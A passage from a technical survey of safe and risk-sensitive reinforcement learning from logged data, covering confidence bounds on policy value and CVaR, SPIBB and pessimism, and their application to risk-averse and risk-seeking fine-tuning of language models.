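On the mountain car task, the single-test algorithm with the exact truncated bound improved the policy with 900 trajectories. Cross-validation reduced the number needed to 400. With the approximate bootstrap bound, Thomas and colleagues got improvements from as few as 50. With 5,000 trajectories, the algorithm found an optimal policy whichever bound it used.

Repeating the procedure made better use of the data, because each better policy visits more of the situations that matter for evaluating even better ones. With 200 trajectories, a single test with the approximate bounds gave a return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Daedalus2, which repeats the procedure, gave between 0.7 and 0.86. Thomas reports that the bootstrap version needed about 1,000 trajectories to improve the policy in an advertising simulator.

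Daedalus2 approved no bad policies in a small grid world or in the advertising task. In mountain car, its error rate stayed below 0.6%, compared with the permitted 5%. These results are encouraging, but the experiments were a weak test of the guarantee. The advertising results came from only ten trials, and the starting policies were easy to beat. In the grid world, the initial return was 0.22 on the same scale. Few candidates were likely to be worse than that, so even a careless test would have approved few bad policies.

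### What approval does not cover

The guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same between logging and use. Thomas and colleagues point out that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because this assumption fails. Computing the importance weights also requires the old policy's probability of choosing each logged action. If the log contains only the actions, the operator must estimate those probabilities, and the guarantee becomes approximate. The minimum is often an estimate too, as it was in these experiments, and δ doesn't account for errors in it.

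The algorithm approves policies based only on their average return, so with enough data it would still replace the safe policy B with policy A, despite A's crashes.

It also rejects many good policies. In the two-action example, any minimum above Gaffke's bound of 0.62 would have excluded a policy whose true value was 1. A result of "No solution found" is therefore weak evidence that no better policy exists.

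### Following the baseline where data are thin

A lower confidence bound (LCB) test accepts or rejects a whole policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that decides separately for each state and action. SPIBB estimates a model of the environment from the log and counts how often each action occurs in each state. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

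| Action | Times in the log | Estimated value | Baseline | Ordinary learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 76 | 5 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

Ordinary learning picks action 3 based on only four trials. SPIBB keeps the baseline's 2% probability of taking that action and improves only the choice between the other two. A variant lets the new policy take a rare action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. The variant has no guarantee, although it usually did better than the original in experiments.

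Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the original version loses at most ζ compared with the baseline, where

ζ = 4V_max / (1 − γ) · √( (2/N) ln( 2SA · 2^S / δ ) ) − (estimated improvement)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible return. Under the formula, a higher threshold gives more safety, but the values are far too large to be useful. In the paper's grid world, with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, returns between 0 and 1, δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 20, the first term is about 128. No policy can lose more than 1, so a permitted loss of 128 guarantees nothing. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million observations for every action in every state.

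In practice, engineers choose the threshold by hand, and the evidence for SPIBB is mostly experimental. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each setting, trained a policy on each, and reported the average performance of the worst 1% of policies. This is a CVaR over data sets, so it measures the harm from an unlucky data set rather than from unlucky episodes.

In the grid world, ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy. This sometimes happened even with a large log, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the log contained only one or two examples of them. For the SPIBB variant, even the worst 1% of results stayed above the baseline. The 2015 approval algorithm was nearly safe but far from optimal. It ran with δ = 0.9, the best setting found in a search. If δ has its usual meaning, that permits an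 error rate of 90%, so the comparison did not test the algorithm under a strict guarantee.

How much SPIBB helps depends on the baseline. With a nearly random baseline, ordinary learning was better and safer than SPIBB on small data sets, because almost any change was an improvement. With a very good baseline, SPIBB was the only safe method.

The two approaches also suit different tasks. The data that importance sampling requires can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, whereas SPIBB's permitted loss grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) when V_max is fixed. However, SPIBB needs counts, which are easy to get only when states repeat. For a simulated helicopter with continuous states, Laroche and colleagues counted similar states and trained a neural network. Ordinary deep learning produced policies that did worse than the baseline, while SPIBB improved on the baseline's average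 and, with thresholds of 8 or more, on its worst 10% of runs. SPIBB also needs the baseline's action probabilities, but *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds when these are estimated from the log.

### Getting more from a small log

Recent work reduces the data SPIBB needs by using knowledge about the task. On an icy grid, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools the data from all actions that share the same unknown probabilities. In two of the paper's tasks, pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100.

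But pooling also made the worst runs worse, because one wrong estimate affects many states. A higher threshold reduced this problem. Engelen and colleagues note that every loss stayed within the theoretical limit, but that limit was about 2,895 in a simulated taxi task, even with a tighter formula than the original.

SPIBB also inherits any danger in the baseline, since it copies the baseline wherever data are scarce. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield, a rule that forbids certain actions. They use the log to put an interval around every transition probability and compute each action's worst-case chance of either entering an unsafe state before a target state or never reaching a target state. The shield removes actions from both the baseline and the new policy when this chance is too high.

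In 1,000 runs on each of four tasks, the shield generally improved both the average policy and the worst 1% of policies when data were scarce. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded policies did better than the average unshielded policy at every data set size.

Much of this gain probably comes from the extra information the shielded method is given about which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. On an 8 × 8 icy grid with about three possible outcomes per action, an action would need nearly 500 observations before its intervals narrowed to plus or minus 0.1. After three observations, the margin is still larger than 1. With small logs, the shield must therefore rely mainly on the known transitions and the list of unsafe states. When no action meets the safety limit, the shield allows the actions that come closest, and the guarantee no longer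 applies there.

Most guarantees of this kind cover fixed logs and small, discrete problems. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to agents that use neural networks and keep collecting data, by limiting how far each update moves from the current policy. On 57 Atari games, its algorithm matched or exceeded PPO.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed log. Its central difficulty is that the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, which is often the estimate with the largest error. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. The agent then uses this inflated value to evaluate earlier states, which spreads the error. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes a common response, which is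 to keep the policy close to actions in the data or to lower the estimated values of other actions.

The second option, pessimism, is to choose the action with the highest LCB at every decision. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the log contains 1,000 trials of action 1 with a mean of 0.6 and four trials of action 2 with a mean of 0.9. With Hoeffding margins and a total error of 5%, the lower bounds are about 0.56 and 0.22, so the agent takes action 1. Unlike the 2015 algorithm, pessimism doesn't need a baseline or a minimum.

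A short argument explains why this works. Let V(π) be a policy's true value and L(π) a lower bound that holds for all policies at once. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest bound and π\* the best policy. Then

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π\*)

and so the loss V(π\*) − V(π̂) is at most V(π\*) − L(π\*). As *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (2022) points out, a tight bound therefore leads to a small loss. Only the gap for the best policy matters, so the log can be uninformative about bad policies without doing harm. An agent that trusts its plain estimates has no such protection, because one overestimated bad policy is enough to mislead it. The price is that the bounds must hold for every policy simultaneously, which makes each of them wider.

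The size of the penalty is hard to set. Laroche and colleagues tested a method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely observed actions. In their grid world, it worked very well on average with a penalty setting of 0.003. At 0.002 or less it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 or more the agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of moving toward the goal. Even at the best setting, some policies trained on small data sets were much worse than the baseline.

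### When pessimism is the best choice

Several papers prove that pessimism is close to the best possible method. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) does so for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) does so for problems with one action per episode. Apart from logarithmic factors, the loss there is proportional to

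√( d / (C · n) )

where n is the number of records, d measures how rich the class of policies is, and C is the smallest probability with which the logging policy takes the best policy's action. With C = 0.1, 10,000 records are worth about as much as 1,000 would be if the log always contained the best action.

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) challenged this conclusion. They studied a choice among several options with a fixed number of logged trials for each. Whether the choice was made by the lower bound, the plain average or the upper bound, the worst-case loss was nearly the smallest possible. They also proved that no method is optimal on every individual problem.

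The results differ because they cover different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues allow the best option to be the one with the fewest trials, and in that case no method can find it reliably. The 2022 result covers only problems in which the log contains enough of the best actions, and pessimism does well on those.

An operator who doesn't know which case applies still has some reason to prefer pessimism. It needs one good option among the well-tested ones, while choosing by the upper bound needs all the bad options to be well tested. If a random three of ten options have plenty of data, the guaranteed loss is lower for pessimism in at least 99% of cases. With only two options, the figure is just 50%. (This compares theoretical limits, though simulations by Xiao and colleagues also produced cases in which each method won.)

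*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which pessimism can keep an agent from finding the better of two options. The log covers only one option, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, a pessimistic agent chooses this option forever, even if the other always gives a reward of 1. The paper's proposed agent instead maximises its average return over many models that fit the data, and it keeps learning after deployment. It tries the unknown option for a while, because it would lose only a little reward if that option is worse and gain a lot if it is better.

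On 33 standard data sets, this agent was competitive with the leading pessimistic methods and achieved the best result so far on seven. It did best when the logged behaviour was poor, which fits the theory, since a poor log rarely contains the best actions. But its advantage comes from experimenting after deployment, which reintroduces the dangers of exploration.

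## Bounding the worst outcomes from logged data

The approval test of Thomas and colleagues bounds only the average return, so it can approve policy A even though that policy crashes in 5% of episodes. To rule out such a policy, an operator needs a lower confidence bound on CVaR that also accounts for disasters missing from the log.

### A band around the return distribution

Let F(x) be the probability that the return is at most x, and let F̂(x) be the share of n observed returns that are at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far apart these two curves are likely to be. For an LCB only one side matters. With probability at least 1 − δ,

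F(x) ≤ F̂(x) + ε for every x at once, where ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Keramati and colleagues lowered the curve to make an agent optimistic. Here the operator raises it by ε, which gives the worst distribution that the band allows. The raised curve already stands at ε at the lowest possible return, m, so that much probability sits there. The curve can't go above 1, so this probability comes from the highest returns. As long as ε is below α, the CVaR of the raised distribution is

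L = (ε/α) · m + (1 − ε/α) · (sample CVaR at level α − ε)

Suppose the trajectories come from the policy itself, and α and δ are both 0.05. With 1,000 trajectories, ε is 0.039, so the bound assigns the lowest possible return to 77% of the tail. With 100,000 trajectories, ε is 0.0039 and the share is 8%. With fewer than about 600 trajectories, ε is larger than α, and the bound equals m regardless of the data.

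Although every run of the safe policy B returned 4, 1,000 runs give a lower bound of about −76 if the operator knows only that returns are at least −100. With 100,000 runs, the bound rises to about −4.

The bound is this loose because the band has the same width everywhere, although F̂ is much more accurate in the tail than in the middle. With 1,000 returns, the standard error of F̂ is 0.016 at the median but only 0.007 at the 5% quantile.

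Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula offers a way around this. For any fixed target y,

CVaR(α) ≥ y − ( y − E[min(R, y)] ) / α

so an LCB on the mean of min(R, y) turns directly into an LCB on CVaR. The operator has to choose y in advance or set aside part of the data for choosing it. With y = 4 and Gaffke's bound on the mean, 1,000 runs of B give −2.2 instead of −76. Showing that B's CVaR is above 0 takes about 1,560 runs this way and about 405,000 with the DKW band. B is the most favourable case, since its returns never vary, but the DKW band is a poor choice for small α in general.

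### Reweighting the distribution function

When the log comes from another policy, each trajectory counts in proportion to its importance weight w:

F̂(x) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · 1{Rᵢ ≤ x}

On average, this weighted curve equals the evaluation policy's distribution function, provided that the behaviour policy can produce every trajectory the evaluation policy can. But the DKW inequality does not obviously apply to it. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) point out that the curve's steps have unequal heights that need not add up to 1, and that the trajectories may come from several behaviour policies.

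Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, proved a replacement for problems with one action per episode. They cap the curve at 1 and show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is nowhere larger than

ε = w_max · √( 8 ln(4/δ) / n )

where w_max is the largest possible weight. A second version is often narrower:

ε = 4 w_max ln(4/δ) / n + 2 √( 2M ln(4/δ) / n )

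where M is the mean squared weight. If returns span a range D, the error in the estimated CVaR is then at most Dε/α. The same ε also limits the errors in the mean, the variance and many other measures, so an operator can examine all of them without lowering δ for each.

The constants are large. Even when the two policies are identical and every weight is 1, the first formula gives 0.187 for 1,000 records, more than four times the width of a two-sided DKW band. The operator needs about 14,000 records before ε falls below α = 0.05. If the largest weight is 10, the requirement rises to 1.4 million records, although the second formula reduces it to about 35,000 when M is 2.

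Huang and colleagues also built a doubly robust version, in which a model predicts the whole distribution of rewards and the weights multiply only the model's errors. The corrected cumulative distribution curve can decrease or fall below 0, so they replaced it with its running maximum and clipped the result to between 0 and 1. They tested the method on classification data sets converted into decision problems. On one with five actions, it reached a given error with about a tenth of the data that plain weighting needed. On a set of handwritten digits, the model was poor at first, and the doubly robust version did worse than plain weighting until it had about 1,000 records.

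On the five-action data, Huang and colleagues found that the variance estimate from their weighted curve had about a seventh of the squared error of an earlier estimator designed for variance. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the doubly robust version had the lowest error for CVaR at α = 0.05. These results apply to the estimates, not the guaranteed bounds. At 1,000 records, the guaranteed bound for the doubly robust version is about four times as wide as the one for plain weighting, because the proof does not tighten the bound when the model is accurate.

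*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the approach to tasks with several steps. The conversion to CVaR stays the same, so any improvement in the estimated curve carries over to the risk estimate.

### Bounding the curve at a few points

Chandak and colleagues handle long episodes differently. They pick a few key returns, and at each one they bound the probability that the evaluation policy's return is at most that value. Each probability is a mean, so they can use the truncated bound of Thomas and colleagues. The error probabilities of the separate bounds must add up to at most δ. A distribution function never decreases, so these bounds also limit its values between the key returns.

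Suppose the lowest possible return is −100, and the upper bounds on probability are 2% for a return of 0 or less and 6% for a return of 4 or less. In the worst distribution that fits these bounds, 2% of episodes return −100 and the next 4% return just over 0. At α = 0.05, the tail consists of the 2% at −100 and another 3% at just over 0, so the lower bound on CVaR is (0.02 × (−100) + 0.03 × 0) / 0.05 = −40. Chandak and colleagues credit Thomas and Learned-Miller with this way of computing a CVaR bound from the band's upper edge.

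The guarantee holds for logs from several behaviour policies and for partially observed environments. It covers every property of the return distribution at once. But the method uses whole-trajectory weights, so it needs far more data for long episodes.

This problem is worse for the tail, and a log that is good enough to bound a new policy's mean return may be useless for bounding its tail. In the earlier example with two actions and 20 steps, every trajectory returned 1, the lowest possible return was 0, and Gaffke's bound on the mean from 100,000 trajectories was 0.62. The operator therefore cannot rule out that up to 38% of the new policy's episodes return 0. Since this is far more than 5%, the bound on CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0, although the true value is 1. For the milder 0.6/0.4 policy, the bound on the mean is about 0.994 and the bound on CVaR is just under 0.9.

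Chandak and colleagues tested their band on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a grid world. Its bounds on the mean were about as tight as the specialised truncated bound, and its bounds on the variance often needed only a tenth as much data as a specialised method. The comparison covered four properties at once, so each specialised bound had to run at an error probability of δ/4. An operator who cares about only one property could run the specialised bound at δ and get a somewhat tighter result. Bounds on CVaR and variance needed more data than bounds on the median. Bootstrap intervals were much tighter throughout but have no strict guarantee.

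The band can also allow for a changed environment. If the change moves the distribution function by at most s at any point, widening the band by s keeps it valid. The CVaR bound is very sensitive to this widening. At α = 0.05, setting s = 0.02 moves another 40% of the tail's probability to the lowest possible return.

### Bounding the variance

A bound on the variance gives indirect information about the tail. The obvious estimate, the sample variance of the weighted returns, is wrong. In the 20-step example every return is 1, so the true variance is 0, but the weighted returns have a variance of about 19,800, all of which comes from the weights. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, start instead from

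Var(R) = E[wR²] − E[wR] · E[wR]

and estimate the last two factors from separate halves of the log, so that no weight multiplies itself. The estimate is unbiased, although it can come out negative.

An upper bound on the variance requires an upper bound on E[wR²], but truncation gives only lower bounds because the rare extreme values of wR² are all large and positive. Subtracting ξ, the largest possible value of R², before weighting solves this. The quantity w(R² − ξ) is never positive, so its extreme values are large and negative, and truncating them gives an upper bound on its expectation. Adding ξ back then gives an upper bound on E[wR²].

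In 100 trials on each of three simulated tasks, the guaranteed intervals were conservative. The bootstrap intervals were tighter but could fail more often than the permitted 5%.

With a lower bound on the mean and an upper bound on the variance, the operator can use

CVaR(α) ≥ mean − (standard deviation) · √( (1 − α) / α )

At α = 0.05 the multiplier is about 4.4. For policy A, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 24, this gives −100, which is exactly right. For a normally distributed return the correct multiplier is about 2.1, so using 4.4 makes the bound far too pessimistic. Bounding the tail directly is usually better.

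### Choosing a policy by its lower bound

All of these methods evaluate a policy that somebody has already chosen. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, use the reweighted distribution function to choose one. Their log contains separate one-step decisions, each with a context (a patient's test results, for instance), an action and a reward. From a given class of deterministic policies, they pick the one with the highest value of

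(estimated risk measure) − L · width(π)

The term width(π) bounds the error in the policy's estimated distribution function, and the bound must hold for every policy in the class at once. The constant L converts that error into an error in the risk measure. For CVaR, L is D/α, as in the work of Huang and colleagues. The chosen policy is then worse than the best policy in the class by at most 2L times the best policy's width. As with risk-neutral pessimism, poor data on the other policies do not weaken this guarantee.

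(They define CVaR as the average of the highest rewards, so maximising it would mean seeking risk. Their upper bounds apply equally to the average of the lowest rewards, with the same L.)

Some policies take actions that the logging policy never takes in certain contexts. The earlier risk-neutral method in *Policy learning "without" overlap* gives such a policy an infinite penalty. Wan and colleagues keep it in the running and treat each record from those contexts as if the reward had been the lowest possible. The width is

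width(π) = (σ + 2) · √( (8/n) · [ ln(20/δ) + d ln(nK²) ] ) + r

where r is the share of records that carry no information about π, K is the number of actions and d measures how rich the class of policies is. σ grows when the logging policy rarely takes π's actions. If it takes them with probability p in every context, σ is 1/p.

This works well for the mean but less well for CVaR. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the informative records all have a reward of 1, and r is 2%. At α = 0.05, the missing 2% make up 40% of the tail, so the estimated CVaR is 0.6. The penalty subtracts another r/α = 0.4, leaving 0.2 before any allowance for sampling error. A valid lower bound doesn't need this penalty, because the estimate already counts the missing records as 0. Even without the penalty, the bound drops to the lowest possible reward once r reaches α.

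A doubly robust variant uses a model's predictions for contexts where the log lacks data. The width of its confidence interval then depends on the model's error in those contexts, which the operator can't learn from the log.

### How far the optimality result reaches

Suppose the logging policy takes the best policy's action with probability at least C in every context. Apart from logarithmic factors, the loss is then at most proportional to

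L · √( d / (C · n) )

The bound scales with n, d and C as it does for the best risk-neutral methods, and Wan and colleagues conclude that general risk criteria require no extra data. This conclusion does not hold for α, because L contains 1/α. At α = 0.05 the bound is 20 times the one for the mean, so guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about 400 times as many records.

If the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and d = 5 and δ = 0.05, the penalty for the mean falls below the full range of rewards at about 7,300 records. The penalty for CVaR at α = 0.05 does so at about 4.6 million. With fewer records, the algorithm might still choose well, because the penalty here is the same for every policy and doesn't affect their ranking, but the guarantee would be uninformative.

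The paper also gives a lower bound meant to show that no method can achieve a better rate for CVaR and similar measures, but the proof doesn't establish this for CVaR at risk levels α of 0.25 or below. In its hard problems, every reward is 0 or 1, and every policy gets a 0 in at least a quarter of cases. The worst α fraction of outcomes is then all 0, so every policy has a CVaR of 0 and a learner loses nothing by choosing the wrong one.

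A different set of hard problems would probably fix the proof. Wang, Kallus and Sun used options that fail with probability close to α, and the number of trials needed to tell those apart grows as 1/α. This suggests that the rate in n is right for CVaR, but that the factor of 1/α in the loss could perhaps shrink to 1/√α.

Wan and colleagues report no experiments and give no procedure for finding the policy with the highest bound. Finding it could be hard in a large policy class because the estimate jumps whenever a deterministic policy switches actions.

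The one-step setting also avoids the main difficulties of reinforcement learning. If a task has 20 steps and the logged data come from choosing between two equally likely actions at each step, only about one trajectory in a million matches a given deterministic policy at every step, and that trajectory has an importance weight of about a million. The best policy for static CVaR may also need to track the reward accumulated so far. Wan and colleagues leave tasks with several steps to future work.

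### Offline training for longer tasks

For long tasks, several algorithms drop importance weights and instead train neural networks to be cautious. Two from 2021, O-RAAC (Urpí, Curi and Krause) and CODAC (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani), learn the whole distribution of returns for each action. Wan and colleagues explain that such methods guard against unfamiliar actions by either constraining the policy or penalising those actions. O-RAAC keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour, while CODAC lowers the predicted returns of unfamiliar actions.

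Suppose a rarely logged action has a predicted CVaR of 9 and a well-tested one has a predicted CVaR of 4. A penalty of 6 reduces the first to 3, so the agent chooses the second. The penalty accounts for uncertainty due to limited data, which is separate from the randomness in returns that CVaR accounts for. But both algorithms apply CVaR to the remaining return in each state, so they share the flaw that Lim and Malik found in that rule.

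1R2R (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) uses one mechanism for both kinds of risk. It learns several models of the environment and, while training the agent, makes the worst of their predicted next states more likely. Where data are scarce, the models' predictions differ more, so the worst one is especially bad and the agent learns to avoid those regions. Because 1R2R changes the probabilities at every step, its objective is an iterated risk measure.

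The evidence for all three comes mainly from simulations. O-RAAC reached a higher CVaR than risk-neutral methods on simulated robots. CODAC learned cautious navigation from the logs of risk-neutral agents. 1R2R was competitive on standard deterministic tasks and did better than earlier methods on risk measures in stochastic tasks.

The theoretical guarantees for these methods apply only in limited settings. Ma and colleagues proved that CODAC's predicted quantiles fall below the true ones in problems with finitely many states. According to Wan and colleagues, the guarantees for 1R2R require normally distributed transitions. They describe a 2024 algorithm by Zhang and colleagues as the first provably efficient method for risk-aware offline reinforcement learning, but it covers only entropic risk.

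None of these results gives an operator a usable LCB on the CVaR of a particular trained network, but the operator can compute one from trajectories not used in training, as in the single-test procedure for the mean. If the episodes are too long for importance weights, the only remaining assumption-free option is to run the policy, preferably in a simulator, and bound its CVaR from those runs.

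## Applying the methods to language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and a complete answer is a trajectory. The return is usually a single score given at the end. It may come from an automatic check, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution, or from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Training a language model on a reward model's scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

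### Where the randomness comes from

Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so returns vary only because prompts differ and the model samples its tokens. Tool use is closer to the earlier examples because a website or program can respond differently each time. In both cases the policy conditions on the whole history, which gives it the memory that static CVaR can require.

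For a single prompt with fixed scores, risk aversion doesn't even conflict with the average. Always giving the highest-scoring answer maximises both the mean and the CVaR at every α. A conflict arises only if something prevents this. The network may have to share its parameters among many prompts, training may stop early, or the designer may penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. RLHF usually includes such a penalty:

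G = r − c · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here r is the score of answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting model, and c is the weight of the penalty. The average of the log term is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

The flat tail recurs with pass-or-fail checks. At α = 0.1, training on each problem's CVaR helps only with problems that the model already solves about 90% of the time.

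### Hard prompts and unlucky answers

A designer also has to choose which distribution the tail is taken from. Suppose 10% of prompts are hostile and every answer to them scores −2. On the other 90%, one answer in twenty scores 0 and the rest score 10. The table compares two ways of computing CVaR at α = 0.1.

| | All answers pooled | Each prompt separately, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Now | −2 | 4.3 |
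| After removing the slips on ordinary prompts | −2 | 8.8 |
| After raising hostile prompts to 5 | 2.75 | 5 |

Pooling the returns from all prompts fills the tail with responses to hostile prompts, so occasional slips on ordinary prompts don't affect the CVaR. Averaging a separate CVaR for each prompt rewards removing those slips far more than handling hostile prompts, and a model can get a good average while failing badly on a rare kind of prompt. Pooling suits an operator who worries about the worst conversations overall, and separate CVaRs suit one who wants to protect every user from an unlucky sample.

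*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses a single tail pooled across prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate tail for each prompt. The later paper says the earlier method also uses per-prompt tails, but the earlier algorithm draws one answer for each sampled prompt and ranks the whole batch together.

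### Training on the lowest scores

After each batch, Chaudhary and colleagues' 2024 method updates the model only on the answers with the lowest returns. To avoid blindness to success, it starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive text and gradually tightens the risk level, as Greenberg and colleagues do.

The update is an ordinary PPO step on the selected answers. An answer gets credit when its return exceeds the critic's prediction for that prompt, whereas a true CVaR gradient would subtract the VaR from the return. The method therefore resembles ordinary training on difficult prompts, which may be why it works so smoothly.

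The tasks were to continue film reviews positively and to continue toxic comments harmlessly. The table shows average scores for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the most negative or toxic test prompts.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

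Each RLHF result is an average of three training runs. The film-review scores varied so much between runs that their improvement could be due to chance, but the toxicity gains are clearer. In a single run with the larger GPT-J, the film-review tail score improved from −1.51 to −1.11.

Chaudhary and colleagues also report better scores than ordinary RLHF over all prompts. The average return within training batches fell only because the algorithm had dropped the high-scoring answers from them. A method that gives up average reward for safety shouldn't improve both, so the ordinary RLHF model had probably not reached the best possible average. The risk-averse model may also have moved further from its starting point. Its perplexity on a fixed set of positive texts, which is higher when the model assigns them lower probability, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

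### One model for every risk level

A model trained at one α can't become more cautious on request. Liu and colleagues therefore give the model α as an input. They add five small sets of adjustments to its attention layers, and a tiny network mixes these adjustments according to α.

A second network predicts the tail threshold η from the prompt and α. Both networks train on Rockafellar and Uryasev's variational form of CVaR, with η as the target and G as the return. After each sampled answer, the threshold is updated by the same rule as Prashanth's running estimate of the VaR. The language model's update penalises answers in proportion to how far their returns fall below η. Each round uses 8 prompts with 32 answers each, so at α = 0.1 only about three answers per prompt are in the tail. Predicting the threshold lets the algorithm pool what it learns from different prompts.

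Liu and colleagues trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. They used film reviews, RealToxicityPrompts and a safety task covering 19 categories of harm. The base models were Pythia-70M, Pythia-2.8B and, for the safety task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At test time they sampled 64 answers per prompt and averaged the scores of the lowest-scoring fraction α. The table gives the safety scores for Pythia-70M, where higher means less harmful.

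| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| No fine-tuning, α stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Trained only at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Trained only at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

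The risk-conditioned model nearly matches four separately trained ones, with about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a single fixed model. But the model trained only at α = 0.1 does almost as well at every level, so on this task an operator could always use the most cautious setting. The score measures only harmfulness, so it does not penalize unhelpful refusals. Being able to adjust the risk level is more useful for film reviews. On that task, the model trained at 0.1 scored 0.66 at α = 0.2 and 0.79 at α = 0.8, while the model trained at 0.9 scored 0.29 and 0.89. The risk-conditioned model scored 0.67 and 0.90.

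These numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. The film-review scores are probabilities, so they can't exceed 1. But the model trained at 0.9 reportedly averages 0.69 on its worst 60% of answers and 0.89 on its worst 80%, which would require the answers in between to average 1.49. In addition, all 60 scores for fixed-level models based on Pythia-2.8B equal the Pythia-70M scores plus a constant (0.05 on safety, 0.01 on film reviews and 0.005 on toxicity). For Llama, 18 of the 20 scores are higher by exactly 0.11 and the other two by 0.12. Separate training runs on such different models would hardly ever produce this pattern, so the results for the larger models don't count as independent evidence.

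Because Liu and colleagues put the KL penalty inside the CVaR, the same policy is best at every α. The policy with the highest average G gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · e^(r/c), which makes G the same for every answer. With no spread in G, its CVaR equals its mean. CVaR can never exceed the mean, so no other policy can have a higher CVaR. For example, suppose the starting model finds two answers equally likely, their scores are 0 and 1, and c = 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 27% and 73%, so 27% of its answers still score 0, even though G is 0.62 for both.

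Changing α would therefore have no effect on a fully trained model that was flexible enough. In the experiments, however, raising α from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the average of the worst fifth of safety scores from 8.55 to 6.12. This effect must come from unfinished training or from the limits of the network. A designer who wants α to control harmful answers should apply CVaR to the score alone and subtract the KL penalty separately.

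### Seeking risk in reasoning tasks

For maths problems, some researchers want training to be risk-seeking rather than risk-averse. Ordinary training raises the chance that a single answer is right (pass@1), but it often narrows the model to a few familiar approaches, so the chance that at least one of k answers is right (pass@k) can stall or drop.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, maximise (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] for each prompt. This is entropic risk with the sign reversed, and it moves from the mean towards the maximum as β grows. Their algorithm modifies GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each problem and credits each answer with its score minus the group's average. The new credit is

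(1/β) · ( exp(βr) / (group average of exp(βr)) − 1 )

With 16 answers scored 0 or 1, the credits are:

| Correct answers in the group | Each correct answer, GRPO | Each correct answer, β = 4 | Each wrong answer, GRPO | Each wrong answer, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 2.89 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.94 | −0.25 |

A lone success on a hard problem counts three times as much as before, and a rare mistake on an easy problem counts about a quarter as much. At β = −4, which makes the objective risk-averse, the lone success would get only 0.25.

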